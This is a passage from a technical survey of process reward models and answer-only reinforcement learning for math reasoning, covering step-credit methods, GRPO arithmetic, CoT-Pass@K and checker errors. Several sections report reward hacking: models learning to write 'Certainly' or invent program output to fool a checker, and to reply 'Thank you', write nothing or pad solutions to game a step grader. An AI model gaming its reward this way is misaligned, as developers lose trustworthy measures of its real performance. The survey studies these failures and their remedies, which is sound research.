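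Ding and colleagues' PRM also reports too many errors on difficult problems, accepting only about half of the correct solutions in the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. The correction does not address lucky answers to problems that the completer usually solves, because they accept those solutions without sampling.

### Learning which step to blame

Several newer methods assume a particular connection between steps and final answers, then train step scores to fit the answers as well as possible, rather than turning the answers into a separate label for each step. Two solutions from earlier sections are good tests of each assumption because both contain a flawed step but reach the right answer. One is the long solution to the quadratic, which begins with (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, then finds and repairs the mistake. The other is "x = 3 because 3 is prime".

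Jia and colleagues assume that a solution with a wrong answer contains at least one error and that a solution with a right answer contains none. This makes the task multiple-instance learning, in which a model learns to label individual items from labels on groups of items. Comparing many solutions helps, as it does in outcome grading, because bad steps appear mostly in failed solutions, while sound steps also appear in successful ones.

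They prove that the training loss is lowest only when the PRM judges every partial solution correctly, provided that the assumption holds, sound beginnings appear often enough in successful solutions, and the constant α in their weighted average is small enough. In practice, a very small α concentrates training on a single point in the solution, so they used α = 1 in their main experiments.

A larger α also has a drawback. Suppose the PRM estimates the probability that an error has occurred as 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 over five steps. With α = 0.2, the three sound steps carry less than 3% of the weight. With α = 1, they carry about 40%, so a wrong final answer raises their error estimates too. This fits Jia and colleagues' results, in which raising α lowered F1 on GSM8K and raised it on the two olympiad-level sets, where more solutions contain errors.

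A PRM trained using only the final answers from Math-Shepherd's dataset reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on the rollout labels for the same solutions. Another experiment combined PRM800K's human step labels into one label per solution, which recorded whether the solution contained any error. A PRM trained on these labels almost matched one trained on the step labels. So leaving out the location of errors may do little harm if the verdict on the whole solution is right. The bigger problem may be that a correct final answer is an unreliable sign of sound reasoning.

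Both test solutions break the assumption. Their answers are right, so training lowers the error estimate at every step, including the flawed ones. The PRM will still treat the wrong factoring as a likely error if it usually leads to wrong answers in other solutions. It will do the same with the remark about primes if the training set has enough equations on which the remark fails. The PRM therefore learns how often a flaw occurs alongside a wrong answer. Jia and colleagues list flawed reasoning behind right answers as a limitation.

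### Implicit PRMs

An implicit PRM is a language model that developers train on final-answer labels and then use to score steps. Its score for a step depends on how much the training changed the probability of writing that step:

step score = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

If β is 0.05 and training has tripled the probability of a step, the step scores about 0.055. The solution's score is the sum of its step scores, and training compares only this sum with the answer label.

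Jia and colleagues object that every step in a solution then gets the same training signal, whatever it contributed to the result. In their comparison, an implicit PRM had an F1 of 32.5. The two EurusPRM models, also implicit PRMs, scored about 31 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The EurusPRM models located 23.5% and 27.4% of the errors in solutions that reached right answers, well above the 3.8% for the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. But they also flagged errors in more than half of the fully correct GSM8K solutions, so some of their successes may come from over-reporting errors.

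On the test solutions, the right answer raises the total, but the total doesn't distinguish the bad factoring from the step that repairs it, so the bad factoring gets credit too. As with GRPO, only failed solutions with the same flaw can offset that undeserved credit.

### Conditioning each step on the earlier ones

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, a different team from Qwen's, call their method conditional reward modelling. Their PRM estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at step t, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The probability that it is still on course after T steps is:

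S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

For the milk solution that fails at step four, the values of h might be 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.10. The chance that the solution is still on course is about 0.91 after step three, 0.18 after step four and 0.16 at the end. The reward for each step is ln(1 − h(t)), which is about −1.61 for step four and no lower than −0.11 for any other step. The rewards add up to ln S(T), so each reward shows its step's share of the blame.

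Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores, but only after training their PRM on each step separately. Here training adjusts the product itself, pushing S(T) towards 1 when the final answer is right and towards 0 when it is wrong.

The answers alone weren't enough. The method also uses first-error labels for the failed solutions, which come from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports how well the PRM selected solutions to 500 MATH problems with different amounts of this extra information:

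| Share of first-error labels used | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| All | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

Without these labels, the PRM did worse as the number of solutions it could choose from grew, which suggests that it gave high scores to some bad solutions. Half of the labels provided most of the benefit.

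In this method, a solution "goes wrong" when it reaches a point from which it can no longer produce the right answer. Neither test solution goes wrong in this sense, so training pushes every h(t) in them towards zero. The method is consistent, but it measures something closer to step value than to soundness, so a PRM that followed the definition perfectly would accept the remark about primes.

### Allowing for repairs

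*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* drops the assumption that an error is permanent. At each point the current argument is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For every step, the PRM estimates a break probability b, that the step introduces an error into a valid argument, and a repair probability r, that it fixes an invalid one. If g is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, then afterwards:

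new g = g × (1 − b) + (1 − g) × r

In the quadratic, suppose the wrong factoring has a break probability of 0.90. The argument starts valid, so g falls from 1 to 0.10. If we treat the check and the new factoring as a single step with b = 0.05 and r = 0.90, g then rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.91. The bad step gets a low score and the solution ends with a high one, as it should when the solver repairs the error.

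The method learns from two kinds of data. Human step labels, from a fifth of PRM800K, teach it to judge points inside a solution, and a larger set of final-answer labels teaches it to judge the end. Together they gave an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench. Without the step labels it was 56.2, and without the answer labels 58.3. Forcing every repair probability to zero lowered it only to 64.5. (ProcessBench asks for the first error, so it gives little credit for recognising a later repair.)

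The remark about primes still causes trouble because no later step repairs it. The solution's answer label pushes the final state towards "valid", so the PRM can fit the label only by giving the remark a low break probability or by crediting a later step with a repair that never happened. This method also depends partly on discarding conflicts, because a language model had already filtered the answer-labelled solutions to keep the ones it was confident about, which left fewer such cases in the training data.

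### Doing without the answer

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model (PRM) without step labels or final answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability that a general language model assigns to each sign. They represent each candidate for the first error as a row of plus signs followed by a minus.

Suppose the model's probabilities of a plus sign after three steps are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The probability that the first error is at step three is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.60. The probability of no error is about 0.26, and the probability that the first error is at step one or two is about 0.15. The method uses logarithms of these probabilities and scores many solutions together, so the model can use earlier ones as examples. It then trains a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score.

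Scoring solutions together could produce a very high joint score when every solution in the batch had the same verdict, regardless of where the real errors were, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

Their PRM beat the same language model judging each solution separately on all four parts of ProcessBench. The gain was largest on the two olympiad-level sets, where F1 rose from 29.4 to 42.7 and from 26.6 to 39.8. Its average F1 was about 48, higher than for most PRMs trained on rollout labels but well below those trained with consensus filtering. In best-of-8 selection on three sets of problems, it averaged 60.1%, similar to various PRMs trained with labels, which averaged 60.0% to 60.8%.

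No answer label forces this PRM to accept either test solution. Each sign depends only on the text before it, so a right answer at the end of the long quadratic solution can't affect the sign for the bad factoring at the start. But the method relies on the language model's judgment. If the model accepts "because 3 is prime", the PRM learns to accept it too, with no outside evidence to correct the mistake.

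## What does a model learn when only the answer is rewarded?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends only on a check of the final answer, so the model gets no direct feedback on individual steps. Its steps may still improve if better steps lead to more right answers.

### One reward for every token

With GRPO, the model writes a group of traces for the same problem, and each trace gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each trace with its group:

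advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in a trace more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a trace gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore ranks whole traces but not the steps within them.

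Suppose a model writes four traces to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Trace | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so the roots are 2 and 3. The larger is 3. | Sound | 1 | +1 |
| x = 3 because 3 is prime. | Flawed | 1 | +1 |
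| (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so the roots are 2 and 3. The larger is 2. | Sound until the last sentence | 0 | −1 |
| (x + 2)(x + 3) = 0, so the roots are −2 and −3. The larger is −2. | Flawed | 0 | −1 |

The first and last traces receive the right reward. Rewarding the second teaches the model that being prime makes a number a root, and penalising the third punishes a correct factoring for a slip in the last sentence. The correct factoring receives +1 once and −1 once, which cancel, while nothing offsets the reward for the remark about primes. If the model learned only from this group, it would come to prefer the bad argument.

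When all the traces in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So once a model always answers a problem correctly, training on that problem no longer corrects its reasoning, no matter how many of its solutions contain flawed steps.

### Why the mistakes can average out

Over many samples, sound reasoning should gain if it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this argument into a theorem. Let p be the share of traces whose reasoning is sound throughout. Let α be the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it from α and from β gives the expected advantages:

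sound trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed trace: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, sound traces become more likely and flawed ones less likely.

In the group of four, for example, only the first trace is sound throughout, so p is 1/4, α is 1 and β is 1/3. The sound trace has an advantage of +1, and the three flawed ones average −1/3, because the penalties on two of them outweigh the undeserved reward for the other. But the third trace is flawed under the theorem's definition, so the theorem does not rule out penalizing its correct factoring.

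The theorem requires α to be larger than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. It also requires each group to contain both right and wrong answers and to be large enough to give stable averages. The next table shows how the expected advantages change as flawed reasoning succeeds more often, with p = 0.4 and α = 0.9.

| Success rate of flawed reasoning (β) | Advantage of a sound trace | Advantage of a flawed trace |
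|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

When sound and flawed reasoning succeed equally often, the reward favors neither, but when flawed reasoning succeeds more often, training makes the reasoning worse. This could happen if a solver often makes mistakes when carrying out a long but valid calculation, yet usually guesses the answer correctly from a pattern. Wen and colleagues accept that their first assumption can fail in this way, because a model may have biases from its original training that happen to produce right answers.

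The theorem also averages over all flawed traces, which can hide a flaw that works unusually well. By the same calculation, a flaw that succeeds with probability s has an expected advantage of (s − μ)/σ. In the first row of the table, μ is 0.54, so a guessing method that works 70% of the time has an expected advantage of about +0.32, even though the average for all flawed traces is negative. Training starts to discourage that method only when the model's overall accuracy passes 70%. A flaw that never changes the answer has s = 1, so it can't fall below the average.

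### When a single step has no advantage

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, apply the argument to single steps. They study a simplified model that chooses one operation at each step and trains only on its successful traces. Whether an operation becomes more likely depends on this ratio:

chance of a right answer if the model chooses the operation / chance of a right answer if it doesn't

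The operation gains when the value is above 1 and loses when it is below 1. If the correct operation has a clear advantage at every step, the model learns the whole chain in a training time that grows with the square of the chain's length.

In some problems, a correct step has almost no advantage. Suppose an input contains d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. At each step, the model decides whether to include the next number. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision helps only if all the others are correct too. For a model that starts out choosing at random, the advantage is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 numbers. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are this extreme, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

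A poor starting model can also settle on the wrong steps. In the smallest example, the model makes two choices. Choosing correctly both times always succeeds, choosing wrongly both times succeeds on half of the problems, and mixing the two never succeeds. If the model chooses correctly with probability p₀ each time, a correct first choice leads to success with probability p₀ and a wrong one with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The correct choice is therefore more likely to succeed only when p₀ is above 1/3. A model that starts at 0.40 reaches 100% accuracy, but one that starts at 0.20 learns to choose wrongly every time and gets stuck at 50%.

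Multiple-choice questions create a similar risk because a guess often succeeds. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) reports that questions the model can't solve encourage flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. If a model never reasons soundly about a question, every trace rewarded on that question is flawed. In a controlled experiment, the most useful training questions were the ones where a moderate share of traces reached the right answer.

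### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. RLVR usually raises a model's success rate on a single attempt, but with many attempts the original model often catches up with or overtakes the trained one. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the right answers the original model reached only after many attempts came with flawed reasoning.

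Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.) If D of G sampled traces meet both conditions, then:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K from the other G − D traces) / (number of ways to choose K from all G)

Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. Suppose four of ten traces have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning. With five attempts, Pass@5 is about 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

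The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On two years of the AIME, the trained model kept its lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts, even though the original model caught up on Pass@K. The effect was weaker on two easier problem sets, which the original model could already solve in a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes physics.

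Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning changed. Among traces with right answers, the share with approved reasoning rose from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO, because the rewards provide no training signal when every answer in a group is right.

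### Who judged the reasoning?

All of these results depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that judged each trace several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand on difficult problems and found many cases where the original model had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the same judge and two larger ones on 720 right-answer solutions by newer Qwen models. They edited each solution in several ways and measured how often the judges approved the reasoning:

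| Version of the solution | Original 8B judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 62% | 25% | 54% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any of the judges. The two larger judges mostly checked the final answer, and they were more likely to accept a wrong one when the rest of the solution agreed with it. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the answer lowered approval by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

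A changed number might look like a typo, and the team didn't check whether each change affected later steps. The judges also reject some real traces. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.6 approved 62% of right-answer traces by Qwen2.5 models but 95% of those by newer models. The edited traces lack whatever led Qwen3.6 to reject the older ones, perhaps obvious gaps. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training changed the written reasoning, but weaker evidence that it made the steps correct.

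CoT-Pass@K also adds little to Pass@K for newer models. With 64 attempts, the average gap between the two was 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models but 4.1 for newer Qwen and Gemma models. A newer model often produces dozens of traces with the right answer to a problem, and the judge has to approve only one of them.

Two other studies reach more limited conclusions about what improves. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used language models to classify errors in GSM8K solutions before and after RLVR. The steps became more consistent with each other, especially on problems the model had newly learned to answer, but according to the study, this doesn't make the whole argument valid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the models' internal representations and concluded that training changed which outputs they produced but not how they represented arithmetic errors.

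### Answer-only training against human solutions

Uesato and colleagues had people judge the steps, in experiments that predate GRPO. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They kept the solutions with right answers, trained the model on them and repeated the process. They trained a second copy of the model to imitate the human solutions that come with GSM8K. With a third copy, they started with the human solutions and then used the first method. The table shows the results when each model chose its answer by majority vote.

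| Training | Wrong answers | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answers only | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two models gave nearly the same share of right answers, but the answer-only model's right-answer solutions contained flawed steps much more often. The example about Tyrion's face masks came from this model. The error rates are uncertain because they average the judgments of two annotators who often disagreed. For the answer-only model, both annotators reported an error in 7.9% of right-answer solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. This range overlaps with the range for imitation.

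The poorer reasoning also made it harder to tell which answers to trust. When a reward model withheld the 30% of answers it scored lowest, the error rate among the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the answer-only model.

This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' theorem. Uesato and colleagues didn't measure the first model's trace error rate before training, so its reasoning may have improved and still ended up worse than that of a model trained on human solutions. The last two rows give a before-and-after comparison. Training on answers reduced wrong answers, and the small rise in the trace error rate was not statistically significant. The share of all problems with both a right answer and sound steps, calculated by multiplying the two success rates, went from about 69% to 70%. The theorem predicts a rise in that share, but this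 one is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Does the model use its written reasoning?

A reasoning trace can be sound without having influenced the answer, for example if the model computed the answer before writing any steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduces two measures to test for this.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately and record the probability of its original answer. They compare that probability with the one after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and average the differences over all the cuts. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer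 before the reasoning as after it.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A trace like "Carry out the operations in order" would probably fail, while one that includes the result of each operation could pass. The test is lenient because GPT-4o mini can fill in missing steps.

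Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is sound. A model that relies heavily on a false step can score high on CIR, and a correct trace scores near zero if the model didn't need it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles and manipulations of lists or grids, rewarding only its final answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

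This is probably because the model didn't need written reasoning for many of these tasks. To test this, the team trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, answering directly worked about as well as reasoning first, and was 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

The first of two remedies that worked was to train on a few good traces before starting RLVR. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, the team used traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. With 64 of these traces per task, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without them. Larger sets of traces also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

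The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the answer reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, without lowering accuracy. A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its trace, so the team also tested a stricter version of SR that removed paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. But the extra reward didn't help on tasks that the model almost never solved. *CRoS* (2026) applies the same idea with a reward based on scrambled traces, and reports better accuracy and answers that depend more on the reasoning.

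### When the answer check makes mistakes

So far, the answer check has been correct even when the steps were not. Real checkers also reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. If these mistakes are random, they mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal shrinks by a factor of:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

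They compare two checkers on 500 MATH problems, and J is about 0.90 for the rule-based one and 0.50 for the language model. If all the checkers' mistakes were random, training would still move in the right direction with either one, but about half as fast as normal with the language model. In one experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

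A checker's mistakes can do more harm when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that made particular kinds of mistakes.

| Checker's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement |
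| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses |

False rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False acceptances caused the stalls and the collapse. Learning to begin responses with "Certainly" did no damage, because those responses usually contained correct arithmetic, but it earned full reward and so left the model no reason to improve further. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that model, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker.

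The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the models' final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the true value. This lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the checker pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer with flawed steps is also a false acceptance. A model can learn to produce such answers, just as it can learn to write "Certainly". Egashira and colleagues measured only answers, so their results don't show that reasoning stalls or collapses in the same way. But Wen and colleagues' results on easier training problems resemble a stall, since nearly every answer earned full reward while flawed steps remained.

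### Why training records can't reveal the errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, a developer cannot find accepted errors by studying the training run. Their argument compares two worlds with the same model and the same checker. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, responses, rewards and changes to the model follow the same distribution. No method that uses only this record can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no such method can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses.

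The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. Reading the responses provides new information, so Moya and colleagues recommend audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the accepted responses. Their correction uses these labels to make the known errors less likely without slowing the growth in accepted responses.

One experiment used a task much like grading by final answer. A small Qwen model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker graded only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong about the rest. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were fully correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing about a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

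The example exaggerates the danger because the researchers had first trained the model to copy the hint some of the time, and the hint made cheating easy. Checking digits is also much easier than checking mathematical reasoning, where experts often disagree about errors in the steps that lead to a right answer.

### Which flaws the reward can remove

The conflicting results make more sense if we consider how often a particular flaw leads to a wrong answer. AIME answers are hard to hit by chance, so careless reasoning usually fails and answer rewards discourage it. Wen and colleagues found their clearest improvement on AIME. On many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the model could find the answer without written reasoning, so a vague trace succeeded as often as a careful one and the reward favoured neither.

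GSM8K contains both kinds of flaw. A wrong subtraction usually makes the final answer wrong, so training on answers should make it rarer. Writing that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" doesn't affect the answer if the multiplication is right. Imitating human solutions discourages such sentences because people seldom write them, which may explain much of the difference that Uesato and colleagues found.

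The choice of models adds some uncertainty, since 44 of the 46 studies that Gupta and Joshi count as having trained a model used a Qwen model. Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but some suspect the model had already seen the problems. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Higher accuracy after RLVR therefore does not by itself show that the reward taught a model which reasoning works. This is less of a concern for Wen and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, because the exam took place after their model's training data ended and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on it.

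Missing justification is probably the hardest flaw to remove by rewarding only answers. A solver that skips a proof loses no reward when its guess is right, and it avoids several steps where it could make a mistake. This fits Mang and colleagues' catalogue, in which such gaps made up most of the flaws that remained after answer-only training.

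## What changes when step scores are added to the reward?

Under answer-only training, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Adding step scores lets a developer reward the guess less, but the developer then needs a rule for combining two grades that may conflict. The rules researchers have tried differ most in how they reward a right answer with flawed steps and a solution that starts soundly but ends in a wrong answer.

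### What each rule pays

Suppose we have three solutions to the milk problem. The first is sound and reaches $616. The second also reaches $616, but only because errors in steps three and four cancel. The third is sound until step four, which adds the leftover milk, and ends at $784. A step grader gives 0.9 to each step it accepts and 0.1 to each step it rejects. It rejects the steps with errors, as well as the third solution's fifth step, which uses the wrong number.

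| Rule | Sound, right answer | Errors cancel, right answer | Sound start, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half answer, half average step score | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Lowest step score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Answer, but only if every step passes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train only where the grades agree | Kept | Usually dropped | Dropped if other failures score lower |
| Total progress, starting from a 70% chance | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 |

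Combining the step and answer grades lowers the reward for the solution with cancelling errors only from 1 to 0.79. It also gives some reward for the sound beginning of a solution that ends in a wrong answer. This can help on hard problems, where every answer in a group may be wrong and the answer check alone gives the model nothing to learn from, but it also rewards wrong answers.

Using the lowest step score as the reward ignores the final answer, so it treats both kinds of conflict the same way and works on problems without an answer key. Rewarding a correct answer only if every step passes is stricter, and a single mistaken rejection removes the whole reward. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a sound 20-step solution has about a one-in-three chance of receiving no reward.

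Progress rewards give both solutions that reach the right answer the same total, divided differently among the steps. In the failed solution, using the invented rollout counts from earlier, steps one to three gain a total of 0.175 and step four loses 0.75, so the penalty falls on the correct step. If the solver's chances of reaching the right answer after each step of the cancelling-error solution are 0.75, 0.75, 0.10, 0.95 and 1, step three loses 0.65, but step four, which contains the second mistake, gains 0.85, the largest reward in the solution.

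### Adding up the scores

Summing the step scores favours long solutions. Five steps at 0.9 sum to 4.5. Eleven steps at 0.8 and one at 0.1 sum to 8.9, so the solution with a step that is almost certainly wrong gets nearly twice the reward. Taking the minimum instead reverses the order (0.9 against 0.1), and so does taking the product (0.59 against 0.009).

Averaging the step scores reverses it too, but a model can raise the average by padding its solution. Adding ten correct but pointless lines, each scored 0.95, to the failed milk solution raises its average from 0.58 to 0.83.

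In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of the trouble with step rewards on the usual reinforcement learning practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. In one of their examples, a solution has three planning steps, which the PRM scores highly, followed by six steps of working that contain errors. Summing makes the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely, so the model can raise its reward by planning without ever solving the problem.

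Their alternative credits every step up to the worst one with the lowest score, and gives later steps nothing. To approximate this, they reweight the scores:

new score = old score × e^(−old score/T) / (sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps)

Low scores get most of the weight, much as high error estimates do in Jia and colleagues' weighted average. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the twelve-step solution now totals about 0.11, and the five-step one still totals 0.9.

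They trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K, then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems with each of three rewards: answer checks alone, the PRM's step scores alone, and step scores on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Steps, plus some answers |
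|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by the 80th update average accuracy was around 30%, lower than before training. Training with step scores under the new rule reached the same accuracy as answer-only training in about 30% as many updates.

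The combination did best for all three models, but the 53.3% probably overstates its advantage. Nine tenths of its lead over answer-only training comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions on which it got nine more right. Each figure also comes from the best version of the model saved during training.

### How models exploit step scores

When Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone, taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. After 270 updates, the step reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. This kind of PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can't detect that the solution is about to end, and "Thank you" contains no mathematical error. Checking answers on a tenth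 of the problems prevented the reward hacking.

An unsuitable baseline caused another failure. The team compared each solution with the average score per step of the others in its group, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which left the PRM almost nothing to grade separately.

Answer checks don't prevent every failure. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores, the model started to repeat itself at great length in solutions that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. The answer check gave these solutions full reward, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. Giving repetitive solutions zero reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the team's detector missed.

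*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports that adding raw step rewards to the outcome reward may make training collapse for agents that carry out tasks, but that its method of rescaling them kept training stable.

A process reward model (PRM) can mislead training even if the model being trained never learns to exploit it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that solutions with wrong answers averaged 0.558 out of 1 on its step grader. On one problem, the model had to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was tidy, and the grader gave it 0.736.

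Their remedy is to subtract the average step score of the group's wrong-answer solutions, here 0.643, from the score of each wrong-answer solution. The wrong-answer solution in this example keeps a bonus of only 0.093 for scoring above that average. Solutions with right answers keep their full step scores.

The test used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight solutions per problem. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 74.9% with the subtraction, 67.8% without it and 68.4% with answer-only training. However, training with the unadjusted step scores did better than answer-only training on AMC 2023 and Minerva Math.

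Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract only from wrong solutions, which also removes a push towards wrong answers. This is probably why the subtraction helps. They argue that it reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, which would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution. In a separate test with four solutions per problem, subtracting the group average from all of them gave 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for their method.

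### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to add rewards without changing which behaviour earns the most. Give every partial solution a number Φ, called its potential, and pay each step the change:

bonus for step t = Φ(t) − Φ(t−1)

(If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus is γΦ(t) − Φ(t−1).)

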